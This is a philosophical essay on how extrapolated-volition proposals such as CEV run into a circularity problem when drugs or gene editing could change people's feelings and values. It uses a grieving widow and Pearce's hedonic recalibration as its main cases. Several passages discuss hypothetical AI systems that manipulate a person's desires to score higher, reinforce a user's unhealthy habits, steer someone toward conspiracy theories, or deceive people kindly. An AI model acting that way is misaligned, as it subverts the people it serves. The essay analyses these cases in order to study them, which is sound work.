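# Extrapolated values and technology that changes how people feel: the circularity problem

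## Extrapolating what people would want, and technology that changes how they feel

Extrapolation, in ethics and in some proposals for the design of artificial intelligence, means working out what a person would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. Its defenders think that people's present wishes often rest on ignorance or haste, and that their corrected wishes are a better guide to what would help them. The method is hard to apply to technology that changes how people feel, because a drug, an implant or an edited gene that alters pleasure, pain and mood may also alter what a person wants. Whether people would want such a change after careful thought may then depend on whether we imagine them as having already had it.

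A widow has been grieving for some months. She sleeps badly and cries often, but she does not want to stop grieving, because she thinks that missing her husband is part of having loved him. A doctor offers her a safe treatment that would end both her grief and her wish to grieve. She would still remember her husband, and afterward she would be glad that she had taken the treatment, but she turns it down.

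No such treatment exists, but philosophers have discussed similar ones. *Good Grief?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, starts from the *Odyssey*, where Helen puts a drug in the wine that keeps anyone who drinks it from weeping for a day, even over a murdered brother. The post then considers a medication that would permanently remove the tendency to grieve. It suggests that such a drug might take away only the unpleasant feeling, so that Telemachus could still think fondly of his missing father and go looking for him. In a *New Yorker* passage that Greenberg (2010) discussed on the AskPhilosophers site, Louis Menand imagined a milder pill that relieves the sleeplessness and weeping but does not weaken love or memory. A person could take either drug, as described, and still believe that the dead deserve grief. The widow's treatment is harder to judge because it would remove her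 objection to it.

Her wish to grieve is not obviously a mistake, either. Cholbi (2017), in *Finding the Good in Grief*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's remark that, after a death, "it seems better for you to be pained by the loss" than to be indifferent. Cholbi's main example is Augustine, who lost a close friend and kept seeking out reminders of him. Cholbi reads this as a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires and feelings. Augustine wanted to undergo something he would otherwise have wanted to avoid. On Cholbi's account, people grieve for those who helped make them who they are, and they learn something about themselves by grieving. The pain is part of that experience, not something they put up with in order to have it. Even someone who doubts this explanation can grant that the widow knows what grief is like and has her reasons.

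### Fred and the two boxes

A much easier case shows why anyone would look past what a person asks for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A follows his request without helping him.

Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, describes what went wrong in several ways. Fred would have been happier on opening box B. If he gets box A, he will look back and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond and named box A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known the one relevant fact, he would have asked for box B himself. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. A helper can't observe a person's volition directly, so the helper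 needs a procedure for inferring it from facts about the person.

For Fred, all these descriptions point to the same box, but for the widow they give different answers. She would probably feel happier after the treatment, which counts in its favor. Yet she has not guessed wrong, and she already knows every fact about the treatment. Looking back does not settle the matter, because she will be glad of whichever choice she makes.

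### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted to find a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He proposed that such an AI should first act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Extrapolated wishes are those people would have if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". He meant CEV as a starting procedure, so the AI would replace itself with some other arrangement if people's extrapolated wishes favored one.

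The diamond case is an example of knowing more. Thinking faster covers both having more time to think and being more intelligent. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see and prefer a far simpler way after thinking for another week.

Yudkowsky illustrates the condition about the people we wished we were with a story in which Fred now intends to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he is doing it to protect others, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, finds that this Fred would be horrified at the plan, and concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation itself therefore changes how Fred feels. This is justified because Fred already wishes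 to be rid of his hatred, whereas the widow has no such wish about her grief.

Growing up farther together means the extrapolation should model people arguing with and influencing one another, rather than each person deciding alone. Yudkowsky wanted a model of humanity's wishes to include the social forces that make people kinder.

Yudkowsky sets two further requirements for combining the results. The first is agreement, which depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference in 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one in 60 percent. The second is that a person's volition should draw only on desires that the person would want it to draw on. The procedure would check whether Fred wants a given desire included before determining what his volition favors. Yudkowsky admitted that he was still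 working on the order of evaluation, because the output of CEV would shape the future that CEV uses as input.

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how trustworthy an extrapolation is, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

An extrapolated wish has *spread* when it is unpredictable. For example, there might be a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, and nothing available now could settle whether they will.

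*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, a person's volition is muddled if they would not want a banana after getting it but would complain if they did not get it.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance, the person would find the wish incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

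These measures don't explain what is odd about the widow's case. Each of her possible futures is easy to predict, so there is little spread. Her case is nearly the opposite of muddle, because she would approve of either outcome, while a person with a muddled wish would complain about both. It is less clear how distance applies, because she can understand why her treated self would be content without coming any closer to agreeing. Yudkowsky thought that distance might depend on technology. He placed Fred's rejection of the murder at a medium distance, but suspected that people who routinely modified themselves would see regret after a modification as a short distance, much like Fred's regret over the box. That is a guess about how people would come to see such regret, and it leaves open whether they would be right.

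### Hedonic tone, the set-point and the treadmill

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. It varies from hour to hour, but psychologists have long held that it varies around an average level of well-being that is fairly stable for each person, called the hedonic set-point. The hedonic treadmill is the tendency to return to that level. A promotion lifts someone's mood and a burglary lowers it, but both effects wear off. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, write that the classical theories rule out lasting change and attribute the set-point mainly to heredity. Hughes, in *Group Pressures for Technological Mood Management*, reports a common estimate that genes and neurochemistry account from birth for about half of the variation in everyday happiness. This estimate is about differences between people, so it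 does not mean that half of any one person's happiness cannot be changed.

The strict version of the treadmill has not held up. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* and proposed five corrections. Contrary to the original model, people do not return to a neutral state. Set-points differ between people, partly with temperament, and the same person may have more than one. They usually resist change but can move under some conditions. Some people adapt to an event that permanently shifts other people's set-points.

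### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to move that baseline far beyond its present range. In his 1995 online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he argued that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He still defends the plan thirty years later, and distinguishes it from keeping everyone at maximum pleasure all the time.

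In an interview with Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce sketched present human experience as a range from −10 to +10, with zero as the point between unpleasant and pleasant, then asked his listener to imagine a range from +70 to +100. The numbers are only illustrative. Mood would still rise and fall in response to events. A person at +72 would have reason to want whatever brings +95, and a dip could warn of injury or failure as pain does now. But the worst moments would be richer than the best anyone has today. Pearce calls these states "information-sensitive gradients". Hedonic recalibration would produce them by raising the set-point while preserving responsiveness to events.

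People who felt constant maximal pleasure would lose their responsiveness to the world. Pearce's example is wireheading, direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system. Rats that can trigger it with a lever press the lever until they collapse. "Pleasure" may be the wrong word for what they feel, since Pearce thinks the regions involved are better called "desire centers", but the feeling no longer carries information about food, danger or other rats. Pearce grants that most people find the prospect repellent, partly because it seems to make a mockery of relationships and culture. Recalibration is meant to leave people engaged with the world, and Pearce said in an interview with Joy (2025), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, that a higher set-point does not oblige anyone to change their values.

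Pearce's case for genetic change is less secure than his case for gradients. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, a blog essay by reductholism, who acknowledges help from an AI model, notes that Pearce treats the treadmill and the set-point as nearly the same thing. His argument requires a baseline that gene editing can shift but wealth and social reform cannot, because otherwise genetic change might be unnecessary. The findings of Diener and colleagues weaken the claim that only genetic change can shift the baseline, but they do not show that genetic change would fail.

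Under Pearce's scheme, a husband's death would still affect his widow. Her mood might fall from +95 to +70 for a time, and the drop could lead her to turn to her friends or his letters, but it would never feel bad. Someone who shares Augustine's wish to be pained by a loss would have to decide whether such a dip is still grief.

### What can alter feeling now

Pearce divides the means into genes, drugs and electrodes, and only drugs are widely used for mood. He told Raal that current antidepressants fail to adequately treat about half of people with clinical or milder depression, though this is an advocate's estimate, not the finding of a clinical review. He also said that one obstacle to better drugs is that the mu-opioid system, which he considers the part of brain chemistry most involved in hedonic tone, is also the part most associated with addiction.

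Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021), in *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, planned a trial with 48 people whose grief remained severe and disabling a year or more after a death. By their estimate, this condition affects 7 to 10 percent of the bereaved. Participants were to take either a placebo or naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors and is prescribed for alcohol and opioid dependence, every day for eight weeks. The researchers reasoned that yearning for the dead resembles a craving. Sweeney (2026), in *Why some grief never fades*, reports newer research linking the same disorder to disruption of the brain's reward systems. Gang and colleagues predicted that naltrexone would reduce the yearning and also dampen the rewards of social bonding, so they planned to measure how close participants felt to the living as well as to the dead.

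Yearning is a want as well as a feeling, so treating grief with naltrexone was partly an attempt to change what the griever wants. *Impairing Social Connectedness*, a peer-reviewed reply, objected on similar grounds, arguing that the approach demeans the relationship with the person who died and cuts grievers off from the people who could help them. The investigators stopped the first trial with nine people enrolled because they could not recruit enough participants, according to its registry entry, *Naltrexone Treatment for Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)*. A second trial, at Texas Tech University, ended early with seven patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder (NPGD)*. DecenTrialz's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder* dates it from August 2023 to February 2025. Both trials were too small to show whether naltrexone eases grief or causes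 the harms its critics feared.

Electrodes are further from everyday use. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current through a chosen region of the brain. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and researchers have tried it for severe depression. None of this provides the steady, adjustable well-being that Pearce has in mind.

Germline editing for mood is still a proposal. It would change embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit a higher set-point. Pearce cites people such as Jo Cameron, whose set-point is naturally and unusually high, as evidence that such a life is biologically possible. He wants researchers to study these people for hidden drawbacks before anyone copies their genes. Pearce told Joy that the "reproductive revolution" had stalled after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had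 edited the genes of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Pearce expects suffering to last several more centuries.

The widow's problem arises with any treatment that changes both a feeling and the person's opinion of the feeling, so it does not depend on that timetable. Here the "original self" is the widow before the treatment, and the "modified self" is who she is afterward. The question is whose verdict counts when the original self refuses a change that the modified self would be glad of.

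## How the circle arises

A doctor could try to settle whose verdict counts by extrapolation, asking what the widow would want if she knew more and thought for longer. The doctor has to imagine her thinking in some mood, and the answer may depend on which. She will probably refuse the treatment if she is still grieving, but she will accept it if the doctor imagines her without grief. To choose between these two imagined widows, the doctor would already need to know whether she should lose her grief.

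The general argument has three premises, in which "affective make-up" means a person's hedonic set-point, how strongly events affect their mood, and which things they find pleasant or painful.

1. What anyone should do about a person's affective make-up depends on that person's extrapolated values.
2. A person's extrapolated values depend on the affective make-up they have during the extrapolation.
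3. The make-up they should have during the extrapolation depends on what anyone should do about their make-up.

Someone who accepts all three has nowhere to begin.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 holds only for people who accept extrapolation as the standard. In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (2009) proposes a version of that standard in which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He lists questions this leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The widow's case depends on both. A mind free of grief might be the ideal place from which to judge grief, or the worst, and "we" might or might not include the person she would be after the treatment.

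Yudkowsky claims less than this. He says that CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. The circle therefore affects the two proposals differently. If Lewis's formula defines value, there is no fact about what is good for the widow until someone breaks the circle. But a procedure such as CEV can start from an imperfect guess, as long as later rounds would correct it.

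Someone who thinks suffering is bad regardless of what anyone would want on reflection can reject all of premise 1. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, rejects part of it. The paper describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because the test of a correct answer is always what humanity would want. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that applies whatever anyone wants, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. An AI that followed CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception. An AI held to the floor would not, so it would not slip the drug into the widow's tea. The floor doesn't settle whether she should take the drug knowingly, since a grieving person and a contented one can be equally accurate, honest and competent.

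Premise 2 is false for many questions. Fred wants the box with the diamond whether he is cheerful or gloomy. But the circle requires the premise only for questions about feeling, where the case for it is good. Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve depends on it, because Fred's view of the killing reverses once the extrapolation reduces his hatred. In the model Yudkowsky describes, the AI would start from a detailed picture of a person's mind, then add knowledge, let the modeled person think for a year, or see what they believed after growing up for fifty more years. A mind modeled in that much detail has moods. Removing them would not make it neutral, because a Fred without feelings would lose his hatred of Steve but might also stop wanting a diamond.

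A defender of extrapolation could answer that, with enough knowledge and time, everyone would come to the same view of grief, whatever mood they started in. If that were true, premise 2 would be false and there would be no circle. This may be true of some feelings, but the widow is a hard case because she isn't missing any facts.

An extrapolation has to assume some emotional make-up, and we don't always trust the one a person already has to judge. This makes premise 3 harder to reject, though it looks the easiest to resist. When a severely depressed man says that nothing is worth doing, most of his friends would rather know what he would say if he were well. Imagining him well treats the depression as a distortion, which comes close to deciding that someone should relieve it. Imagining him still depressed treats depression as a fit state for judging whether to be depressed. Either way, somebody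 has taken a position on his feelings before asking him about them.

Yudkowsky discusses a related proposal to bias the procedure so that it extrapolates compassion and leaves out hatred. He asks where the judgment that compassion is better came from. A human made it, so he would have the AI extrapolate that person's ability to make such judgments instead of building in a list of approved emotions. This leaves the choice to people's present feelings about their feelings. It works well for a depressed man who wants to be rid of his depression. But the widow would be deciding about her grief while grieving, and someone who distrusts her judgment in that state will not accept this.

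So premise 3 is a problem for anyone who wants the extrapolated person to have the *right* feelings, but not for someone willing to use today's feelings as a default and accept the consequences.

### How a change of feeling reaches the verdict

The plainest way is that it changes what a person wants, as the widow's treatment would.

Changing how people feel can also alter how strongly they hold their aims without altering the aims themselves. Yudkowsky's rules for combining wishes give more weight to wishes that people feel strongly about. If half of humanity took a drug that doubled their enthusiasm but left their opinions unchanged, they would gain influence over the result without having persuaded anyone. A sedative would reduce the influence of the people who took it.

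This point carries limited weight, however, because Yudkowsky demotes those rules later in the same essay. He worried that they would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He moved them to a list of features that might suit a pleasant future society, and said that they belonged in the starting procedure only if they did not make the design too hard to replace. CEV may therefore not count emotional strength at all, but any other method that weighs preferences by intensity would still have the problem.

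Finally, if the AI runs the extrapolation again, it consults people whose feelings have already been changed. Yudkowsky expected further rounds, since the first result might be a new procedure for working out what people want. Suppose that, on reflection, ninety people in a hundred would favor raising everyone's set-point, and ten would object that some sorrows are worth having. The AI follows the majority and raises everyone's set-point. At the next round, the objection may have no supporters left, even though the original ten have heard no new argument. Later rounds may therefore fail to correct a bad start, because the people who would have noticed the error have changed.

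Yudkowsky described an extreme version of this in a later essay, *Morality as Fixed Computation*. A programmer tells an AI, "Do what I want." The AI scores outcomes by how strongly the programmer desires something and how much of it exists, so 20 units of something he weakly desires earn 20 points, and 30 units of something he strongly desires earn 60. If what he now wants is scarce, the AI can score higher by making him long for something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. Capping the score does not help, because the AI still gains by giving him a desire it can be almost certain of satisfying. Nor could the AI follow a rule against changing him, since even talking to a person changes them.

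### Extrapolating once, with affect held fixed

A simple way to avoid the circle is to start with the widow as she is today and give her more knowledge and time without altering the systems that produce her feelings. We then ask her about the treatment, act on her answer, and don't ask again. No step depends on its own result.

"Without altering" should mean holding fixed the person's set-point and the way her moods respond to events. Her particular feelings can still change as she learns. If she learns something dreadful, she will feel dread, and a model in which she felt nothing would be a poor model of her.

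*Morality as Fixed Computation* contains an argument for anchoring the question in this way. An ordinary calculator, given 2 + 3, is meant to compute the sum. Yudkowsky imagines another calculator that is meant to compute what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks that moral judgment resembles the ordinary calculator. People who ask what is right are asking a fixed question, roughly how to keep their friends from harm and how everyone can have more fun, along with many other things that they could not list. Argument can change their values, and even what they accept as an argument, but all these changes follow from one starting point. An extrapolation that lets the person's affect vary freely risks working like the second calculator, because the person may approve of whatever state it produces.

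Fixing the starting point has drawbacks, and computer scientists at UC Berkeley have worked out some of them in a formal model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of decision-making to cases where the person an AI serves can change. At each step the person has a "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule for scoring what happens. The AI's actions affect the world and can also move the person from one cognitive state to another, so the same event may score high under the person's earlier reward function and low under their current one.

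One objective that Carroll and colleagues examine scores everything by the person's initial state, which is the formal counterpart of extrapolating once with affect held fixed. Their hypothetical example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. Developers train the chatbot on Charlie's preferences at the outset, when he approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then encourages those habits, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. This is a small case of lock-in, where values persist because nothing remains that would revise them. CEV's extrapolation would give Charlie knowledge and time that the chatbot's developers did not, but these may not be enough if his habits of thought come from his mood.

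The answer also depends on when the extrapolation is done. Suppose the widow has a twin sister who was widowed in the same month and had the same feelings and opinions until last week, when a hospital gave her the treatment by mistake. If both sisters were extrapolated today, the widow would be left grieving and her sister content, and each result would count as what that woman really wants. The hospital's mistake would therefore have determined what is good for the sister. Temperament raises a similar problem, since a person born with a low set-point would be extrapolated as gloomy and a person born with a high one as cheerful.

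Lastly, a strict version conflicts with CEV, which lets the extrapolation reduce Fred's hatred. If his hatred stayed fixed, Fred might think about Steve for a year and still want him dead. An amended version could allow only the changes of feeling that the present person already wants. This would let the extrapolation reduce Fred's hatred but not the widow's grief. But once Fred hates less, he may want a further change that he hadn't thought of before, and somebody then has to decide whether to consult this changed Fred.

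### States that recommend themselves

A problem can be solvable even when two things in it depend on each other. For example, a system of equations with several unknowns often has exactly one solution.

Let *a* be an affective make-up. Let *E(a)* be the make-up that a person in state *a* would recommend for themselves after learning and reflecting, with *a* held fixed while they do so. To find it, one asks the person to score each available state and takes the state with the highest score. The circle has a consistent answer wherever

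*E(a) = a*,

that is, wherever a person extrapolated in some state recommends that same state. Such a state is self-endorsing: its occupant prefers to stay in it, whatever other selves prefer.

Sometimes there is only one solution. A severely depressed man who hates his depression recommends being well, so *E*(depressed) = well. Once he is well, he wants to stay that way, so *E*(well) = well. He gives the same answer in both states, so it doesn't matter in which one he is consulted, and the circularity is harmless. Much ordinary psychiatric treatment presumably works like this, which may be why the problem rarely comes up in a clinic.

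Sometimes there is no solution. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His AI assistant could give him the motivation he lacks, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. In each state, he would prefer to be in the other. Yudkowsky's muddled banana eater has the same problem.

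Cases like these require a gap between the available states. Suppose a person's set-point can lie anywhere from 0 to 10 and the recommendation changes smoothly along the scale. Since no one can recommend a set-point below 0 or above 10, the recommendation must equal the person's current set-point somewhere on the scale, so a solution always exists. Asking repeatedly may still not lead to it. If the recommendation is *E(a) = 10 − a*, for example, 5 is a solution, but a person who starts at 2 recommends 8, then at 8 recommends 2, and never reaches 5.

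Sometimes there are several solutions, as with the widow. Suppose her original self and her modified self each score two options from 0 to 10. "Stay" means living with her present make-up, and "modify" means living with the changed one.

| | Stay | Modify |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 6 | 4 |
| Modified self | 1 | 9 |

The numbers are invented, but they fit what we know of her. Before the treatment, she moderately prefers to stay as she is, though she sees some good in the treatment because she would like to sleep. Afterward, she is very glad to have had it and finds the thought of going back dismal. So *E*(original) = original and *E*(modified) = modified. *E* tests only whether a state is self-endorsing, and both are, so it can't rank them. Adding up the scores, or giving one self's scores more weight, would require a further rule that *E* does not contain.

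Carroll and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob currently wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them. If he did become a believer, he would want the system always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. They call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy for the AI is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

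Most readers will side with Bob as he was at the start, since conspiracy theories seem harmful. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematics. Bob might instead be a recluse who wants nobody to draw him into company, but who would defend his friendships just as firmly once he had them. If our sympathies change while the numbers stay the same, the numbers may not be enough to decide which Bob to side with. The same caution applies to the widow's dilemma, where 6, 4, 1 and 9 fit equally well whether the treatment is a cure or a kind of brainwashing.

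Suppose that states lie on a continuous scale, and that people with a set-point near 2 would, on reflection, want to move toward 2, while people near 8 would want to move toward 8. If recommendations change smoothly along the scale, there must be another solution between these two, and it acts as a tipping point. Two people with almost the same temperament who start just to either side of it could end up near 2 and near 8, each satisfied that reflection had led them there.

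In the extreme case, a change makes people content with whatever state they are in. Then *E(a) = a* for every *a*, so every state passes the test, and the test works like Yudkowsky's second calculator.

### The order of evaluation

The order-of-evaluation problem that Yudkowsky acknowledged is a version of this difficulty. He wanted to keep CEV from becoming an infinite recursion, but his essay does not solve the problem.

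Yudkowsky gave a partial answer to the circularity problem when a reader suggested that the vision of a few wise people might be a better goal than the wishes of everyone. He asked how an AI would know who was wise, if not by looking at people's own judgments of wisdom. He said the order of evaluation can't be recursive, but it can repeat until it reaches a steady state. For example, you can't define "flongy" by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier, because you would need the definition before you could start. The process has to start with your current self, who can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You can then ask that wiser self for a better definition, and repeat this while keeping track of the growing distance from the person you began with.

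For the widow, this rule stops at once. Her original self recommends staying as she is, and a second round would give the same result. So the rule does yield one of the two solutions, but which one depends on where it starts. Her treated twin would get the other solution just as quickly. For the reluctant poet, the rule would go back and forth forever.

Yudkowsky would not have objected to a starting procedure that looked for agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, tried a different order of evaluation if it found none, and stopped if that failed too, on the ground that humankind apparently doesn't want anything. This is a sensible precaution against muddled wishes, but the widow gives a clear answer in either order. She refuses the treatment if the AI consults her before deciding about it, and approves of it if the AI first imagines her treated and then consults her. Both orders pass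 the coherence test, and since the AI would try the second only if the first had failed, the outcome would depend on which order the programmers had listed first.

Yudkowsky expected that there might be more than one stopping place on the larger scale too. Different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different final definitions, each consistent with itself, or they might all lead to much the same one. An AI could survey the possibilities and see whether one stood out to extrapolated philosophers. If several remained, each best by its own criterion, he would accept any of them, as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". He compared the programmers' influence on the outcome to that of a bird singing outside their window, since small things have large effects in any case.

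That tolerance is reasonable when most people could live with the differences between the endpoints. It is harder to accept when the endpoints differ in what people feel, because people rely partly on their feelings to judge whether a place is nice to live in. The widow as she is now might see a world in which nobody mourns for long as cold. After being modified, she would find it lovely and think the old world needlessly cruel.

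*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent end. It is meant for a world in which many actors pursue many goals. This approach suits a society in which some people raise their set-points and others don't, but it helps less with a decision that allows only one outcome, such as whether this woman takes this drug, or whether parents edit an embryo that has no present feelings to consult.

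### Where could the ideal conditions come from?

Everything so far depends on how the extrapolation is set up, so a principled way of choosing the set-up would help. Philosophers who think values depend on idealized attitudes could base this choice on one of three things: something independent of the person's attitudes, the attitudes the person actually has, or the attitudes the person would have after idealization.

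The most promising standard independent of anyone's attitudes is full information. A person who knows every relevant fact can't be making Fred's mistake about the boxes. If there are no moral facts beyond our attitudes, a fully informed person also has all the relevant information there is, and the rest is up to them. But facts alone don't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake, as when the widow wants both to sleep and to mourn. The order in which someone learns the facts might also affect where they end up. Theorists often add that the ideal judge should be calm, imaginative or sympathetic, but these additions are value judgments. Requiring calm is especially loaded when the question is how much people should feel.

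It is also unclear whether full information includes experience. Suppose that people who use machines that produce bliss regularly come to value that time above everything else in their lives. The machines give their brains a very strong reward, though of the same general kind that comes from good food, travel or falling in love. Someone who now cares more about other things learns that she, too, would change her mind if she tried a machine. If reading about the bliss is enough to give her full information, she will probably keep her present priorities. If she also needs to know what it feels like, the extrapolation must include her using the machine, and she will then want to go back.

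One could say that she discovered how good the experience is, or that she acquired an addiction she approves of. Both descriptions fit the facts, so choosing between them requires a separate test of which influences are legitimate. The choice matters for Pearce's proposal because someone might argue that only people who have lived between +70 and +100 are competent to judge that life, and most of those people would be ones whose make-up had changed.

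It is more natural to base this kind of theory on the person's actual attitudes, as CEV does when it extrapolates people toward "the people we wished we were". But people's wishes about themselves may conflict, just as their other wishes do. On some nights the widow may wish she were the sort of person who could stop. It is also unclear why a wish about oneself should overrule an ordinary desire. We side with Fred's hope of losing his hatred, but both are his attitudes, and we may be siding with the hope because we think hatred is bad. And if a person's present attitudes determine the procedure, the person can't be wrong about it. Someone might prefer a method that locks in their current beliefs before they have learned very much, and by this standard that choice couldn't be a mistake.

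Defining the right procedure as the one they *would* choose if they were idealized doesn't settle that last problem, because it leaves open how to idealize them. If the answer is "in the way they would choose if idealized", we are back to *E(a) = a*, with procedures in place of moods. Many procedures would meet this condition. A thorough course of brainwashing could convince its victim that brainwashing is the path to wisdom, so approval from people who have gone through a procedure is weak evidence in its favor.

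A compromise would be to idealize the person up to some point and stop. The widow might think for a year, say, with ten friends to check her reasoning. But it is unclear why she should think for one year rather than ten, or who checks the friends. This is an objection to the claim that what she would say after exactly that process *makes* it true that the treatment is good or bad for her. The process could still be a reasonable practical plan, since every real deliberation has to end.

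Defenders of idealization can reply that the various procedures might eventually give the same answers, whatever their details, or at least the same answers to enough questions. It is hard to think of a plausible version of the widow, grieving or content, who would want to spend the rest of her life in agony, and a theory that rules this out is useful. But the plausible versions of her disagree about the choice she actually faces, and what each would choose depends on how that version feels.

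Another reply is that no hypothetical self has final authority, and the widow can treat her possible selves as advisers. She can accept that her modified self would be happy, as a fact about the drug's effects, and still have to decide how much that matters. Her decision partly settles what kind of person she will be, so it isn't a prediction she could get wrong. This reply fits her case well because she makes the decision herself. An AI acting for her, or for people who don't yet exist, can't leave the decision to them in the same way, so it would still have to choose which possible selves to listen to.

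## Whether raising the hedonic set-point leaves values unchanged

If a treatment could raise people's mood without changing their values, much of the circularity problem would disappear, because a doctor could extrapolate a patient's values with or without the treatment and usually get the same answer. Pearce thinks hedonic recalibration would come close to this, and he recommends it even to people who don't share his view that pleasure is what matters.

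### Pearce's mathematicians

Pearce imagines a community of fanatical pure mathematicians who live for beautiful theorems, scorn anything that resembles wireheading, and sincerely say they don't care about happiness. He thinks raising their hedonic baseline would still make their lives far better. They would go on proving theorems without having to start caring about pleasure, and an afternoon of failed proofs would feel richer than their best day does now.

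The argument rests on the claim that hedonic tone, or pleasantness, has no object of its own and can accompany almost anything, whereas a desire is always for something, such as a proof or a sandwich. Pearce compares recalibration to treating depression. A severely depressed man may value nothing except relief. A drug that works lets him value things again without determining which things he values. Pearce expects recalibration to do the same for people who are already well.

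This fits ordinary experience. A mathematician who has slept well enjoys her work more, and she doesn't wake up wanting to be a lawyer.

A treatment can change people's opinions without conveying any. Alcohol, for example, changes what people think is a good idea. Pearce himself says that severe depression can make people nihilistic, or convince them that only the relief of suffering matters. If so, lifting the depression changes their values, though we may think the change is an improvement.

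Another of Pearce's claims is harder to reconcile with unchanged values. He told Raal that pleasure is "the engine of meaning", so that the more pleasurable an experience feels, the more meaningful it seems. If he is right, a treatment that makes mathematics more pleasurable will also make it seem more important. Unless every other pleasure increases to match, some of the mathematician's interests will become more important to them relative to others. Pearce also calls the mathematicians too conservative an example, because we might lack the concepts to understand the desires of much-altered descendants. He expects those descendants would find today's best experiences boring, if they recalled them at all.

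Pearce has expressed doubt about whether recalibration would preserve a person's values. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019), an essay excerpt on the blog Qualia Computing, compares recalibration with converting matter into "utilitronium", a hypothetical substance that would produce nothing but bliss. Pearce suggests that most people dislike the idea of utilitronium partly because they expect to lose themselves in it. Even a radical recalibration, by contrast, "intuitively preserves the greater part of one's values, memories and existing preference architecture". But he adds that whether "such preservation of self would really obtain" is another matter. He also leaves open whether such continuity is ethically significant, and whether the idea of an enduring self makes sense at all. He had earlier discussed the conflict between utilitronium and personal identity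 in *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce, 2013), a collection of his Facebook posts.

Pearce claims, then, that people would expect to keep most of their values. He attaches a similar condition in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum posts. He guesses that most preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy people's preferences, would accept even a radical upward shift if it were done safely, intelligently and conservatively. He calls that condition "a big 'if'".

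### Four things that might stay the same

Four features of a person's values would have to survive a higher hedonic set-point. Suppose one of the mathematicians loves number theory and her brother. These are the *objects* of her values. She has a *ranking*, since she would miss a conference to look after her brother when he was ill. Each commitment has a *strength*, which shows in what she would give up for it. For example, she would take a large pay cut to stay in research. She also has *reasons*. She thinks theorems are worth proving because they are true and beautiful, whether or not anyone enjoys them.

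A treatment could preserve some of these and change others. She might love the same things in the same order but fight less hard for all of them, because losing her job would no longer make her miserable. Or her reasons might change while everything else stayed the same, so that she now did number theory because it felt wonderful. Her colleagues might not notice for years, but the change would show if someone offered her a pill that gave the same feeling without the theorems. She might take it, though she would have turned it down before the treatment.

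Pearce's point about content mainly supports the claim that people would keep valuing the same things. If pleasantness isn't about anything in particular, more of it shouldn't by itself replace an interest in number theory with an interest in golf. But the point doesn't show that people would rank those things the same way, value them as strongly, or value them for the same reasons.

The mathematicians are also an easy case because their values aren't about feelings. The widow, however, wants to be pained by her husband's death. If a doctor raises her set-point so far that nothing can pain her, and her values stay the same, she will want something she knows she can no longer have. Pearce could say that she would feel this disappointment at +72 and so wouldn't suffer from it. That is true, but her wish would still be unsatisfied. If she stopped wishing to be pained, she would no longer have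 an unsatisfied wish, but the treatment would have changed her values.

### Wanting and liking

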